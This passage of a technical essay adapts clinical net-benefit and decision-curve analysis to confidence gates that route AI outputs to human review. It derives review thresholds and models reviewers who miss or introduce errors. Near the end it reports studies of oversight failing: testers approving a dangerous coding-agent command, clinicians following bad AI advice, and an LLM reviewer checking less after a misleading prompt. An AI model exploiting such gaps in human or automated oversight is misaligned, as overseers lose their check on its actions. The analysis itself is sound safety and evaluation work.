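Kerr and colleagues explain that this can't work because a decision curve uses only data on each patient's predicted risk and whether they had the disease. Those data don't measure how much a biopsy harms a patient or how much an early diagnosis helps, so they can't determine the right trade-off. Choosing the threshold where the model's net benefit most exceeds that of treat-all and treat-none is wrong for the same reason.

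Other statistical criteria also leave out the relative harms of false positives and false negatives. Rousson and Zumbrunn used data on 4,658 people from the Framingham Heart Study to predict death from coronary heart disease within 30 years. The cutoff with the highest Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) was 0.306. They kept this cutoff and varied the relative harms. As the threshold implied by those harms moved away from 0.306, net benefit quickly fell below that of treating everyone or treating no one.

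Researchers should choose the threshold, or a range of thresholds, before they evaluate the model. *A local outpatient practice-level prediction model for short-term psychiatric emergency presentation* set its threshold in advance, at a level that treats the harm of a false alarm as about one eleventh of the benefit of a true one.

### How a model can do worse than no model

A model can rank patients well and still have a lower net benefit than a policy that ignores it. Suppose someone divides every risk in the biopsy example by ten, an error Vickers and colleagues use as an illustration in their 2019 guide. AUROC doesn't change, but at a threshold of 2%, the model now flags only the 180 patients whose original risk was at least 20%. Of these patients, 73 have cancer, and the model's net benefit is 0.071, compared with 0.082 for biopsying everyone.

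Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, studied such errors in simulated populations of 500,000 in which 1%, 20% or 70% of people had the disease. They started with perfectly calibrated risks from models with AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.998, then distorted the risks without changing their order. They called a model harmful if its net benefit was lower than that of treat-all or treat-none.

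| Distortion | Where the model could be harmful |
|---|---|
| Risks too high | Below treat-none, at thresholds above the prevalence |
| Risks too low | Below treat-all, at thresholds below the prevalence |
| Risks too extreme | Both of the above |
| Risks too close to the average | Nowhere |

All four distortions lowered net benefit. Predicted risks that are too close to the average do relatively little harm because the model then behaves increasingly like the better default, flagging nearly everyone at a low threshold and almost nobody at a high one. Miscalibration did less damage when the model ranked patients well or when the threshold was close to the prevalence.

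Van Calster and Vickers found the same pattern in real data. They built a model on 150 Norwegian patients to predict whether the tissue left after chemotherapy for testicular cancer was benign, and tested it on 315 patients in Indiana. AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.77, and the predicted risks were too extreme. The model did worse than treat-all at thresholds up to 15% and worse than treat-none between 65% and 90%. Recalibration removed the harm, but they recalibrated on the same Indiana patients they used for the test, so this result is a best case.

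*Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* also cites a comparison of two prostate cancer models, Sunnybrook and PCPT. Sunnybrook underestimated risk at thresholds below the prevalence of 40.7%, and over part of that range it was worse than biopsying everyone. Yet it ranked patients better than PCPT, with an AUROC of 0.67 against 0.61.

A model rarely does worse than both treat-all and treat-none at the same threshold. This happens only when the disease rate is below the threshold among flagged patients and above it among the rest. The gate in the previous section that got its risky and safe groups backwards is an equivalent case. Doing worse than either default is reason enough not to use a model, as it is for a gate.

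Calibration error did no harm in gate A, unlike in these studies, because gate A has only two groups and both are on the correct side of the threshold. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* proves that, if higher scores go with higher risk, a model has the greatest net benefit among all its recalibrated versions exactly when it is calibrated at the threshold. Consistent with this, Van Calster and Vickers found that a model with overly extreme risks lost no net benefit at the one threshold where its predicted risk was correct. Their simulated risks were spread continuously, so an error near the threshold always put some patients on the wrong side of it.

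### Is the threshold too subjective?

One objection to net benefit is that it depends on someone's opinion of how bad a missed cancer is compared with a needless biopsy. Two doctors with different opinions could reach opposite conclusions from the same data, as they would with the blood marker.

Vickers and colleagues accept in their 2016 paper that the ratio is subjective, so they plot net benefit over the whole range of thresholds that a reasonable person might choose. If one model is best across that range, doctors who disagree about the threshold can still agree on the model.

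A urologist's reasoning about prostate biopsy illustrates how to find the range of reasonable risk thresholds. The urologist would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer, which is a threshold of 10%, but has colleagues who might biopsy at a risk of 6% or 7%. The urologist thinks nobody should have a biopsy at a risk below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection. Some older patients might refuse a biopsy unless their risk was at least 15%, but few would refuse at a risk above 20%. The range is therefore 5% to 20%.

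This is a good answer when the range is narrow and one line stays on top. However, choosing the range is also a judgment. An earlier paper on prostate biopsy, *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008), suggested 10% to 40%, though for cancer of any grade. If the lines cross within the range, the choice of model still depends on whose preferences count, though the curve at least makes this visible.

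Doctors still need a threshold to base a decision on a prediction. If nobody can say whether a 40% risk of cancer is high enough for a biopsy, the prediction can't help them decide, however accurate it is.

A range of thresholds can also reflect differences between patients. For cardiac catheterization, an invasive heart procedure, *Decision curve analysis for quantifying the additional benefit of a new marker* (2022) suggests a threshold of about 15% for a younger, healthier patient and 35% or more for an older, sicker one. It recommends showing the curve only between those values.

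The curve averages over all patients, and older patients may have a different distribution of risks, so its value at 35% may not be the model's net benefit for them. Kerr and colleagues constructed an example with two groups whose thresholds were 40% and 60%. For one model, the overall curve showed a net benefit of 0.196 at 40% and 0.134 at 60%, but the actual net benefit was 0.143 in the 40% group and 0.191 in the 60% group. They recommend drawing a separate curve for each group.

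## How is net benefit calculated for human review?

In the net benefit calculation for a confidence gate, a wrong output corresponds to the disease and human review to the treatment. The calculation assumes perfect reviewers, as in the running example, to make it easier to see where the threshold comes from.

### From patients to outputs

| In medicine | In human review |
|---|---|
| Patient | Output |
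| Patient has the disease | Output is wrong |
| Predicted risk | Error probability, *r* |
| Treatment | Review |
| True positive | Wrong output that the gate escalates |
| False positive | Right output that the gate escalates |
| Treat-all and treat-none | Review everything and review nothing |

The two columns are easy to mix up when the AI system itself makes diagnoses. The net benefit in *Cite What You Explore* measures whether the model refers the right patients. A confidence gate instead has to pick out the model's mistakes, so if the model is 97% sure that a patient is ill, the gate will probably release that output.

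Papers on gates also label outcomes differently. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for content moderation, and it calls a right output that the gate releases a true positive and a wrong output that the gate escalates a true negative. Putting these counts into the net benefit formula without relabeling them will give a meaningless result.

### When a review pays

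If an output has error probability *r*, releasing it has an expected loss of *rL*. Reviewing it costs *c* whether or not it is wrong. Review is therefore the cheaper choice when

$$c < rL, \qquad \text{or} \qquad r > \frac{c}{L}$$

The threshold probability is *p*ₜ = *c*/*L*. In the running example, it is 5/100, or 5%.

Pauker and Kassirer's formula gives the same answer. Reviewing a wrong output avoids the loss *L* but still costs *c*, so the benefit is *L* − *c*. Reviewing a right output does harm equal to *c*. The threshold is the harm divided by the sum of the two, which is *c*/*L* again, and the odds at the threshold are *c*/(*L* − *c*). With TP and FP now counting escalated outputs,

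$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{TP}}{n} - \frac{\text{FP}}{n} \times \frac{c}{L-c}$$

In the running example, a needless review has a weight of 5/95, or 1/19. Using *c*/*L* as the weight would give 1/20, which is slightly too low. The error would be larger if a review cost 50 euros, because the correct weight would be 1 and *c*/*L* would give 1/2.

Multiplying net benefit by *n*(*L* − *c*) turns it into money:

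$$\text{saving} = \text{TP} \times L - (\text{TP} + \text{FP}) \times c$$

Net benefit is the loss that reviewers prevent by catching errors, minus the cost of all the reviews. It is the saving compared with reviewing nothing.

### Chow's rule

This threshold predates language models. In 1957, C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation published a design for machines that read numbers printed in magnetic ink on business documents. When a character was ambiguous, the machine could reject it instead of guessing. Chow assigned a loss to each kind of misreading, rejection and correct reading, in dollars or some other unit, and derived the policy with the lowest expected loss.

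A second paper, from 1970, gives the policy for the case where all misreadings are equally costly. The machine should reject a character if the probability of its best guess is below 1 − *t*, where

$$t = \frac{W_r - W_c}{W_e - W_c}$$

and *W*ᵣ, *W*ₑ and *W*c are the costs of a rejection, an error and a correct reading. Rejected characters go to a rescan or to "manual inspection". If a correct reading costs nothing, a rejection costs *c* and an error costs *L*, then *t* = *c*/*L*. Chow's rule is thus a confidence gate with a cutoff of 1 − *c*/*L*, or 0.95 in the running example. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both papers.

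Chow also proved that *t* is the rate at which errors fall with each additional character the machine rejects. Operators can use this to check the gate. At a threshold of 5%, about one in 20 of the least suspicious outputs in the review queue should be wrong. The gate is escalating too much if reviewers find only one error in 100 of these outputs, and probably too little if they find one in five.

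### The threshold theorem

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove the corresponding result for an AI agent that can either carry out a decision or escalate it to a person. An agent with calibrated confidence minimizes its expected cost by escalating every decision in which its confidence is below 1 − *c*/*L*.

The proof looks at what happens when the cutoff, *τ*, rises slightly. The agent then escalates a few more decisions, all with a confidence of about *τ*. Each one adds a review cost of *c* and removes an expected loss of (1 − *τ*)*L*. If *f*(*τ*) is the density of decisions at that confidence, the expected cost *C* changes at the rate

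$$C'(\tau) = f(\tau)\,\bigl[c - (1-\tau)L\bigr]$$

This is negative when *τ* is below 1 − *c*/*L* and positive above it, so the cost is lowest at *τ* = 1 − *c*/*L*.

A second theorem covers an agent whose confidence is always too high or too low by the same amount. If an agent is overconfident by three percentage points, a cutoff of 0.95 is effectively a cutoff of 0.92. The expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction.

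DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju say that the best threshold is unique and that any deviation from it creates avoidable cost. This is true only if some decisions have a confidence near the threshold. Gate A gives its outputs a confidence of either 0.60 or 0.99, so every threshold between those values has the same cost. The theorem also relies on a perfect reviewer, because they define the right answer as the one the person would have chosen.

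*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the same condition for single fields in a document and adds a term for errors that remain after review, which is zero if the reviewer is perfect.

The condition changes slightly for an agent partway through a task, because escalating also saves the cost of finishing the work. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) includes this saving in its threshold for a junior agent that can call on a senior one. If finishing an output in the running example would cost the system another 2 euros, escalating would cost only 3 euros more than finishing, and the threshold would fall from 5% to 3%.

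### The three gates at 5 euros a review

Gate A escalates 2,000 outputs, of which 350 are wrong and 1,650 are right:

$$\text{net benefit}_A = \frac{350}{10{,}000} - \frac{1{,}650}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{19} = 0.0350 - 0.0087 = 0.0263$$

In money, the reviewers catch errors that would have cost 35,000 euros, and their time costs 10,000 euros. The saving is 25,000 euros.

| Policy | Wrong outputs reviewed | Right outputs reviewed | Net benefit | Saving in euros |
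|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate A | 350 | 1,650 | 0.0263 | 25,000 |
| Gate B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Review everything | 500 | 9,500 | 0 | 0 |
| Review nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A perfect gate | 500 | 0 | 0.0500 | 47,500 |

Gate A has the highest ECE of the three gates but is the only one worth installing. Its net benefit is a little over half that of a perfect gate. Reviewing everything has zero net benefit because the overall error rate happens to equal the threshold, so the 50,000 euros of avoided losses equal the cost of 10,000 reviews.

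Gate C would also save 25,000 euros if its cutoff were lowered to 3%. The weight on needless reviews would stay at 1/19, because reviews and errors would still cost the same. The cutoff is a gate setting that an operator can tune on outputs someone has checked, whereas the threshold probability depends only on the costs.

With perfectly calibrated scores, the best cutoff on the error probability is the threshold. Real scores are estimates, and *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns that Chow's rule is unsuitable for them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that errors in the probabilities make the rule suboptimal and proposes a separate cutoff for each class of output. It therefore makes sense to start at 1 − *c*/*L*, try other cutoffs, and measure the net benefit of the chosen one on fresh outputs.

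Net benefit is less suitable for comparing two AI systems. Its maximum is the system's error rate, so a gate can gain less on a more accurate system. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) makes a similar criticism of the clinical version, in which a perfect classifier's score depends on how common the disease is. If a new system makes only 200 errors in 10,000 outputs and has no gate, its net benefit is 0 and its errors cost 20,000 euros. The old system with gate A has a net benefit of 0.0263, but its reviews and remaining errors cost 25,000 euros. An operator choosing between systems should therefore compare total costs.

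### Gate A's decision curve

A decision curve shows how gate A would do at other thresholds. At each one, it assumes that the operator uses the threshold as the cutoff. With the error loss fixed at 100 euros, each percentage point of threshold corresponds to 1 euro of review cost:

| Threshold | Cost of a review in euros | Outputs gate A escalates | Net benefit of gate A | Net benefit of reviewing everything |
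|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.50 | 10,000 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 1.5% | 1.50 | 2,000 | 0.032 | 0.036 |
| 5% | 5 | 2,000 | 0.026 | 0 |
| 10% | 10 | 2,000 | 0.017 | −0.056 |
| 30% | 30 | 2,000 | −0.036 | −0.357 |
| 50% | 50 | 0 | 0 | −0.900 |

Below 1%, gate A escalates everything, so its line matches the line for reviewing everything. At 1% the line drops because the gate stops escalating the safe group. It then declines slowly, crosses zero at 17.5%, and keeps falling until 40%. At that point the gate stops escalating the risky group too, and the line jumps to zero.

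Gate A beats both reviewing everything and reviewing nothing at thresholds between 1.875% and 17.5%, the actual error rates in the safe and risky groups. Between 1% and 1.875%, reviewing everything is better because gate A's error scores are too low for the safe outputs. Between 17.5% and 40%, reviewing nothing is better because its scores are too high for the risky outputs.

*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) isolates the part of net benefit that comes from miscalibration among the flagged cases. For gate A at a threshold of 5%, the scores imply 800 errors in the risky group, more than the system made in total. Someone who took the scores at face value would expect to save 70,000 euros, but miscalibration reduces that by 45,000 euros. A sound estimate of net benefit therefore requires counting actual errors.

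Gate B's curve never rises above the better default, because the gate can only escalate everything or nothing.

### Errors with different costs

So far, every error has counted equally. Chow's first paper already allowed for some errors being more serious than others. In its example, a machine misreading a four as a nine might be a more serious error than misreading it as an asterisk.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, work through a case with two kinds of error. Their model predicts whether the Columbia River will be warmer than 18°C on a given day, a temperature that can harm migrating salmon. An expert can review the prediction. Taking the cost of one review as the unit, they set the cost of missing a dangerous day at 100 and that of a false alarm at 3. They call these figures illustrative and also vary the cost of a miss from 1 to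 500.

The prediction determines which kind of error is possible. If the model calls a day safe, it can only be wrong by missing a danger, so the threshold is 1/100. If it calls a day dangerous, it can only be wrong by raising a false alarm, so the threshold is 1/3. The confidence cutoff is therefore 0.99 for a safe prediction and about 0.67 for a dangerous one.

A single confidence cutoff can't account for the different losses from wrong "safe" and wrong "dangerous" predictions. Suppose the model calls one day safe and another dangerous, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. The expected loss from releasing the prediction is 10 reviews for the first day and 0.3 reviews for the second. The expert should check only the first, but a single cutoff treats both the same way.

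Net benefit is easiest to calculate here as a total, by adding up the harm avoided by each error caught and subtracting the number of reviews. A missed danger counts as 100 reviews and a false alarm as 3. If the expert reviews 200 days and catches 5 missed dangers and 30 false alarms, the net benefit is 5 × 100 + 30 × 3 − 200 = 390 reviews. If the expert instead catches 30 missed dangers and 5 false alarms, the number of errors caught is still 35, but the net benefit is 2,815 reviews.

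When errors have unequal costs, the automatic decision rule may also be a poor one. The river model calls a day dangerous only if the probability of danger is above 50%. On a day with a 30% probability, calling it safe has an expected loss of 30, while calling it dangerous has an expected loss of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. Review costs 1. Most of the saving from reviewing that day would come from correcting the decision rule, which software can do without human review. A fair test compares the gate with an automatic system that already accounts for the costs, and Yu and colleagues include such a system among their baselines.

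Review time can also vary by field. A reviewer might check a date in seconds but need ten minutes for a contract clause. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* concludes that no single confidence threshold is generally best for fields that differ in these ways.

It also warns that a score calibrated for a small piece of text may not be calibrated for the whole document. If a page has five fields, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 4.9%. An operator whose reviewers check whole pages should compare the 4.9% with the threshold.

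### Putting figures on the costs

The review cost is usually the easier one to estimate. Bachar and colleagues multiply reviewers' time by their hourly rate. At 30 euros an hour, the 5 euros in the running example would pay for ten minutes. This works if the organization can buy more hours when it needs them, but not if it has a fixed team with a full queue.

The error loss should be the average loss from a wrong output that takes effect. Suppose half of all wrong invoice totals are discovered later and cost 20 euros each to correct, while the other half go unnoticed and cost 180 euros each. The average is 100 euros. Using only the 180 euros, or the worst case anyone remembers, would overstate the loss.

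Bachar and colleagues use lost revenue to estimate the loss from customers who leave because of moderation errors. They set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an error. A review is therefore worth its cost only if the probability that the output is wrong is above a threshold of about 64%.

For a yes-or-no decision, a review at that cost would never be worthwhile if the probabilities were accurate, because the system could switch answers at no cost whenever its answer was more likely wrong than right. Chow's 1970 paper proves in general that, with two possible answers, the best policy rejects nothing if a rejection costs more than half as much as an error. Some outputs in the moderation study were "inconclusive" and had no opposite answer to switch to, so review could still make sense for those.

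The cost formula also seems to count errors twice. It adds the full error cost for each wrong output that the gate releases, then subtracts the same cost for each wrong output that reviewers catch. Either term alone would be enough. Using both makes catching an error look worth twice the error cost, which lowers the threshold from 64% to 32%. Measuring every outcome against a single baseline, such as reviewing nothing, avoids this.

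When a loss is hard to quantify, such as harm to a child whose case an AI system misjudged, the operator can ask how many outputs, at most, a person should check to catch one error. If the answer is 20, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. Urologists face the same kind of question when they decide how many biopsies they would do to find one cancer.

An existing cutoff also contains an answer to this question, whether or not anyone intended it. If the scores are calibrated, a cutoff of *k* makes sense when an error costs 1/(1 − *k*) times as much as a review:

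| Confidence cutoff | Implied cost of an error, in reviews |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 3.3 |
| 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

Microsoft's suggested cutoff of 0.90 for critical fields implies that a wrong invoice total costs as much as ten reviews. That may be about right for small invoices but is surely too low for large ones. The child welfare prototype also used 0.90 for the agent that reads the initial report in a critical case, which implies that a mistake there is as bad as ten reviews. Probably no one would defend that figure if they saw it written down.

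*Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records with a Fine-Tuned Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes a gate that requires every field on a page to have a confidence of at least 0.99. This implies that avoiding one error is worth about 100 reviews, which is plausible for a land ownership record. But people look at every page in that system, and the gate only decides how thoroughly, so the calculation should count only the extra work of a full review over a lighter one.

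### When the operator can give only a range

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju list the assumption of known, fixed costs as a limitation of their model, since real costs may be uncertain or depend on the context. Often a rough range is enough. Gate A beats both defaults at thresholds from 1.875% to 17.5%. If a review costs 5 euros, this corresponds to an error loss between about 29 and 267 euros. An operator who is sure that an average error costs between 50 and 200 euros can install gate A without a more precise estimate.

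If the range extends past a crossing point, the operator can compare how much each wrong choice would cost. Suppose an error costs 100 euros and a review costs between 1.50 and 5 euros. If a review costs 1.50 euros, reviewing everything saves 35,000 euros and gate A saves 32,000. If it costs 5 euros, reviewing everything saves nothing and gate A saves 25,000. Gate A could therefore save 3,000 euros less than reviewing everything, but reviewing everything could save 25,000 euros less than gate A, so gate A is the safer choice unless the low review cost is much more likely.

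Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, instead propose a family of measures that average the expected cost over all review costs at which review could be worthwhile. A parameter, *n*, sets how much weight each review cost gets. They recommend *n* = 0, which gives the most weight to low review costs, for uses where accepting a wrong answer would be very harmful. Unlike the area under the risk-coverage curve, these measures penalize confidence scores that rank answers correctly but are inaccurate as probabilities.

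This is useful to a developer who doesn't know who will use the system. An operator usually knows more and can average over a narrower range. If all review costs between 2 and 10 euros are equally likely, gate A saves 23,000 euros on average, while reviewing everything loses 10,000 euros.

Some organizations prefer to set a limit on errors without weighing costs. With the invoice gate in *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), the operator chooses the highest acceptable error rate among released fields, and a statistical procedure finds a cutoff that keeps the rate within that limit with a stated level of confidence. This suits an operator who has promised customers a certain accuracy.

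However, an error limit still implies a minimum cost per error. Gate A meets a limit of 2%, because 1.875% of the outputs it releases are wrong. To meet a limit of 1%, the operator would have to review the whole safe group, because gate A's scores can't divide it further. Those 8,000 extra reviews would cost 40,000 euros and catch 150 more errors, or about 267 euros per error caught. The stricter limit therefore makes sense only if a missed error costs at least that much.

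## What if reviewers miss errors or introduce new ones?

Reviewers approve some wrong outputs and change some right ones. Among outputs sent to reviewers, the catch rate, *d*, is the share of wrong ones that they correct, and the spoil rate, *s*, is the share of right ones that they make wrong. A reviewer who notices a wrong invoice total but replaces it with another wrong total hasn't caught the error.

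### The threshold with imperfect reviewers

Releasing an output with error probability *r* still has an expected loss of *rL*. Reviewing it now costs *c* plus the expected loss from errors that reviewers miss or create:

$$\text{release: } rL \qquad\qquad \text{review: } c + r(1-d)L + (1-r)sL$$

Review is the cheaper choice when the second expression is smaller than the first. Dividing by *L* and collecting the terms in *r* gives

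$$r > \frac{c/L + s}{d + s}$$

With perfect reviewers (*d* = 1 and *s* = 0), the threshold is *c*/*L*. If the reviewers in the running example catch 60% of errors and spoil no correct outputs, the threshold rises from 5% to 0.05/0.60, or 8.3%. A spoil rate of 1% raises it to 0.06/0.61, or 9.8%. If the catch rate is no higher than *c*/*L*, no output is worth reviewing.

The spoil rate matters even when reviews are free. If *c* is zero, the threshold is *s*/(*d* + *s*), which is 1.6% for these reviewers. Below that error probability, they create more errors than they correct, so reviewing more isn't always the cautious choice. Gate A's safe group is just above the threshold, at 1.9%, with 150 wrong outputs in 8,000. Reviewers would correct 90 of those and spoil about 79 of the 7,850 correct ones. The operator would pay 40,000 euros for 11 or 12 fewer errors.

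The net benefit formula needs a new weight. Reviewing a wrong output is now worth *dL* − *c* on average, and reviewing a right one does harm equal to *c* + *sL*:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{TP}}{n} - \frac{\text{FP}}{n} \times \frac{c + sL}{dL - c}$$

For reviewers with a 60% catch rate and a 1% spoil rate, the weight is 6/55, and gate A's net benefit is 0.017. This isn't directly comparable with the 0.026 for perfect reviewers, because the unit of net benefit is the value of reviewing a wrong output, which has fallen from 95 euros to 55. An operator comparing two teams of reviewers should convert their net benefits to money first.

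### Gate A with imperfect reviewers

In money, the saving compared with reviewing nothing is

$$\text{saving} = \text{TP} \times dL - \text{FP} \times sL - (\text{TP} + \text{FP}) \times c$$

Gate A escalates 350 wrong outputs and 1,650 right ones. At a 60% catch rate, reviewers correct 210 errors and avoid 21,000 euros of losses. Their time still costs 10,000 euros, so the saving falls from 25,000 euros to 11,000. If they also spoil 1% of the right outputs, they introduce 16.5 new errors on average, which reduces the saving by a further 1,650 euros.

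| Catch rate | Saving with no spoiled outputs | Saving at a 1% spoil rate | Saving at a 5% spoil rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25,000 | 23,350 | 16,750 |
| 80% | 18,000 | 16,350 | 9,750 |
| 60% | 11,000 | 9,350 | 2,750 |
| 40% | 4,000 | 2,350 | −4,250 |
| 20% | −3,000 | −4,650 | −11,250 |

Raising the catch rate by one percentage point gains 350 euros, while raising the spoil rate by one point loses 1,650 euros, because the queue contains almost five times as many correct outputs as wrong ones.

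Gate A loses money if reviewers catch less than about 29% of the errors they see, since 10,000/35,000 is 0.286. With a 1% spoil rate, they have to catch 33%. If a share π of the outputs in a review queue are wrong, the break-even catch rate is

$$d = \frac{c/L + (1-\pi)s}{\pi}$$

Review can therefore break even with worse reviewers when more of the queue is wrong. When people review everything, only 5% of the queue is wrong, and reviewers would have to be perfect to break even. At a 60% catch rate, reviewing everything loses 20,000 euros in the running example, so gate A's lead over that policy grows from 25,000 euros to 31,000.

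Some operators ask reviewers for their own answer without showing them the AI system's. Suppose the decision is yes or no, and a reviewer is right 90% of the time whether or not the system is. This reviewer catches 90% of the system's errors but spoils 10% of its right outputs by replacing them with wrong ones. The threshold is then *c*/*L* plus the reviewer's error rate, or 15%. Gate A saves 5,000 euros with this reviewer, less than with one who catches 60% of errors and spoils 1% of right outputs.

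### The error left after review

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* states its review condition in terms of the probability that a field is still wrong after review, *r*_H. In the notation used here, review pays when

$$r > \frac{c}{L} + r_H$$

The two conditions are the same, because an output is wrong after review if the reviewer missed an error or made one:

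$$r_H = r(1-d) + (1-r)s$$

An operator can estimate *r*_H by auditing a sample of reviewed outputs, but it usually varies with *r*. With a 60% catch rate and a 1% spoil rate, 7.8% of the outputs in gate A's queue are still wrong after review. An operator who treated this figure as a constant would set the threshold at 12.8% instead of the correct 9.8%, and would release outputs worth reviewing. Measuring the catch and spoil rates separately is better.

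The paper also recommends that operators record whether a reviewer corrected an error, accepted an error, needlessly changed a correct output, or passed an ambiguous case on for a further decision. They should also report how often reviewers accept sampled machine errors, which is 1 − *d*, and how often they change correct outputs, which is *s* if every such change makes the output wrong. The paper is theoretical and measures neither rate.

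### Measured reviewer performance

Researchers sometimes simulate the reviewers, as Yu and colleagues did in the Columbia River study. Four other studies measured how real reviewers respond when an AI system is wrong. The reviewers were three groups of people and one language model. None of the four studies used a confidence score to select which outputs the reviewers saw, so none tested a confidence gate.

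Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve a command before running it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. This suggests a low spoil rate, because if nearly all the commands are safe, users wrongly block at most about 3% of them. The approval rate doesn't measure the catch rate, since most of the commands are probably safe.

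To measure the catch rate, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it, and those who had already answered many prompts were less likely to do so. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

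The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a reason to want this result, since it published the comparison while announcing that the classifier would replace the prompts by default. Even so, the true rate could be twice the reported 13.6% and still fall short of what gate A needs.

At a catch rate of 13.6%, gate A would lose about 5,200 euros. It would break even if a review cost 2.38 euros, and clicking on a prompt takes seconds. A quick, careless review can therefore be worth its small cost, although it lets most errors through.

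The testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked (137 of 937), but only 5% of those it allowed (6 of 116). A catch rate measured on all errors may therefore be wrong for the errors that reach reviewers, so an operator should measure it on escalated outputs.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The paper describes the participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told them that the system was 96% accurate, but made its advice correct for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

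The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. All the advice in the last block was wrong, so participants could be correct only by overriding it, which makes 58% their catch rate. We can estimate the spoil rate from the first block, where nine of the ten recommendations were right and participants classified 8.1 recordings correctly on average. Depending on how often they caught the one error, they rejected between 10% and 21% of the good advice. If they caught it 58% of the time, as in the last block, the spoil rate was 16%.

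Reviewers with those rates would make gate A harmful. They would correct about 204 errors and create about 264, and the operator would lose around 16,000 euros.

Most review work is probably easier than this. The participants had only a short recording, its visualizations, the patient's age group and sex, and the place on the chest where the recording was made. A reviewer who can compare an invoice total with the scanned page should spoil far fewer correct outputs. The last block also paired each sound with an image from a different recording, as an extra sign that the system was failing, so bad advice may not be the only reason for its 58%.

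Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, which was meant to make them rely on it less. In the last block, they scored 52%, against 65% for the others. Their initial answers stayed about as accurate throughout, so some must have given up correct answers after seeing the advice. Only six of the 48 participants reported without prompting that the system had become less reliable.

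Reviewers may not learn to correct an AI's errors even when they see the consequences. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians an AI system that wrongly classified fictitious patients as more or less sensitive to a treatment. The physicians then saw how the patients responded but struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted the system.

Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) studied nurses' judgment in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*. The researchers also describe the experiment in an AI Frontiers essay, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). They had 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses review ten historical intensive-care cases and rate their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. The participants worked without AI, with an AI prediction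 of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, with AI annotations on the patient's vital signs, or with both.

Participants were 53% to 67% better at distinguishing emergencies from other cases than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. A drop of 100% means they could no longer tell the two groups apart, and a larger drop means they worried more about the other patients than about the emergencies.

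These figures can't go into the formula, because participants rated patients rather than accepting or rejecting outputs. But they show that an operator can't infer a catch rate from how well people perform without AI. The nurses handled some of these cases easily without AI but misjudged them when the prediction was misleading.

**Financial briefs.** Reviewers can also be language models. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check short briefs that gave nine figures from three companies' filings. The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time. In its prompt, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and an error that reached the client counted as 10 hours.

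In the main comparison, 12 of 40 drafts contained a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true error rate of 30%, the reviewer caught all 12. When the prompt gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per draft and caught only three of the 12, a catch rate of 25%. It corrected the figure every time it looked up a line that exposed an error, so it missed the other nine because it didn't look up the lines that would have exposed them.

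Lijo also tried adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. The reviewer still missed seven of the 12. In 26 of the 40 reviews, it noted that the 3% figure was unverified but did not look anything up.

This is a small experiment on one model with planted errors, and it isn't direct evidence about people. But an operator who uses a language model as a reviewer should be careful what the prompt implies about the error rate.

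### How much checking to pay for

The catch rate partly depends on how much checking the operator allows. In another part of the experiment, Lijo limited the number of lookups. The reviewer caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three, and all of them with nine.

With the values given in the prompt, a single lookup is worthwhile when the error probability is above 3/(0.32 × 600), or 1.6%. The other eight lookups take 24 minutes and catch the remaining 68% of errors, so they are worthwhile above 24/(0.68 × 600), or 5.9%. The best policy here is to release outputs below 1.6%, make one lookup for those between 1.6% and 5.9%, and make all nine for the rest. A gate with a single cutoff can't do this. When free to choose the number of lookups, the reviewer almost always made either none or all nine.

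Lijo also models a reviewer who can check for any length of time. If an output contains an error, the time needed to find it follows an exponential distribution with mean *κ* minutes, so the catch rate after *V* minutes is

$$d = 1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$$

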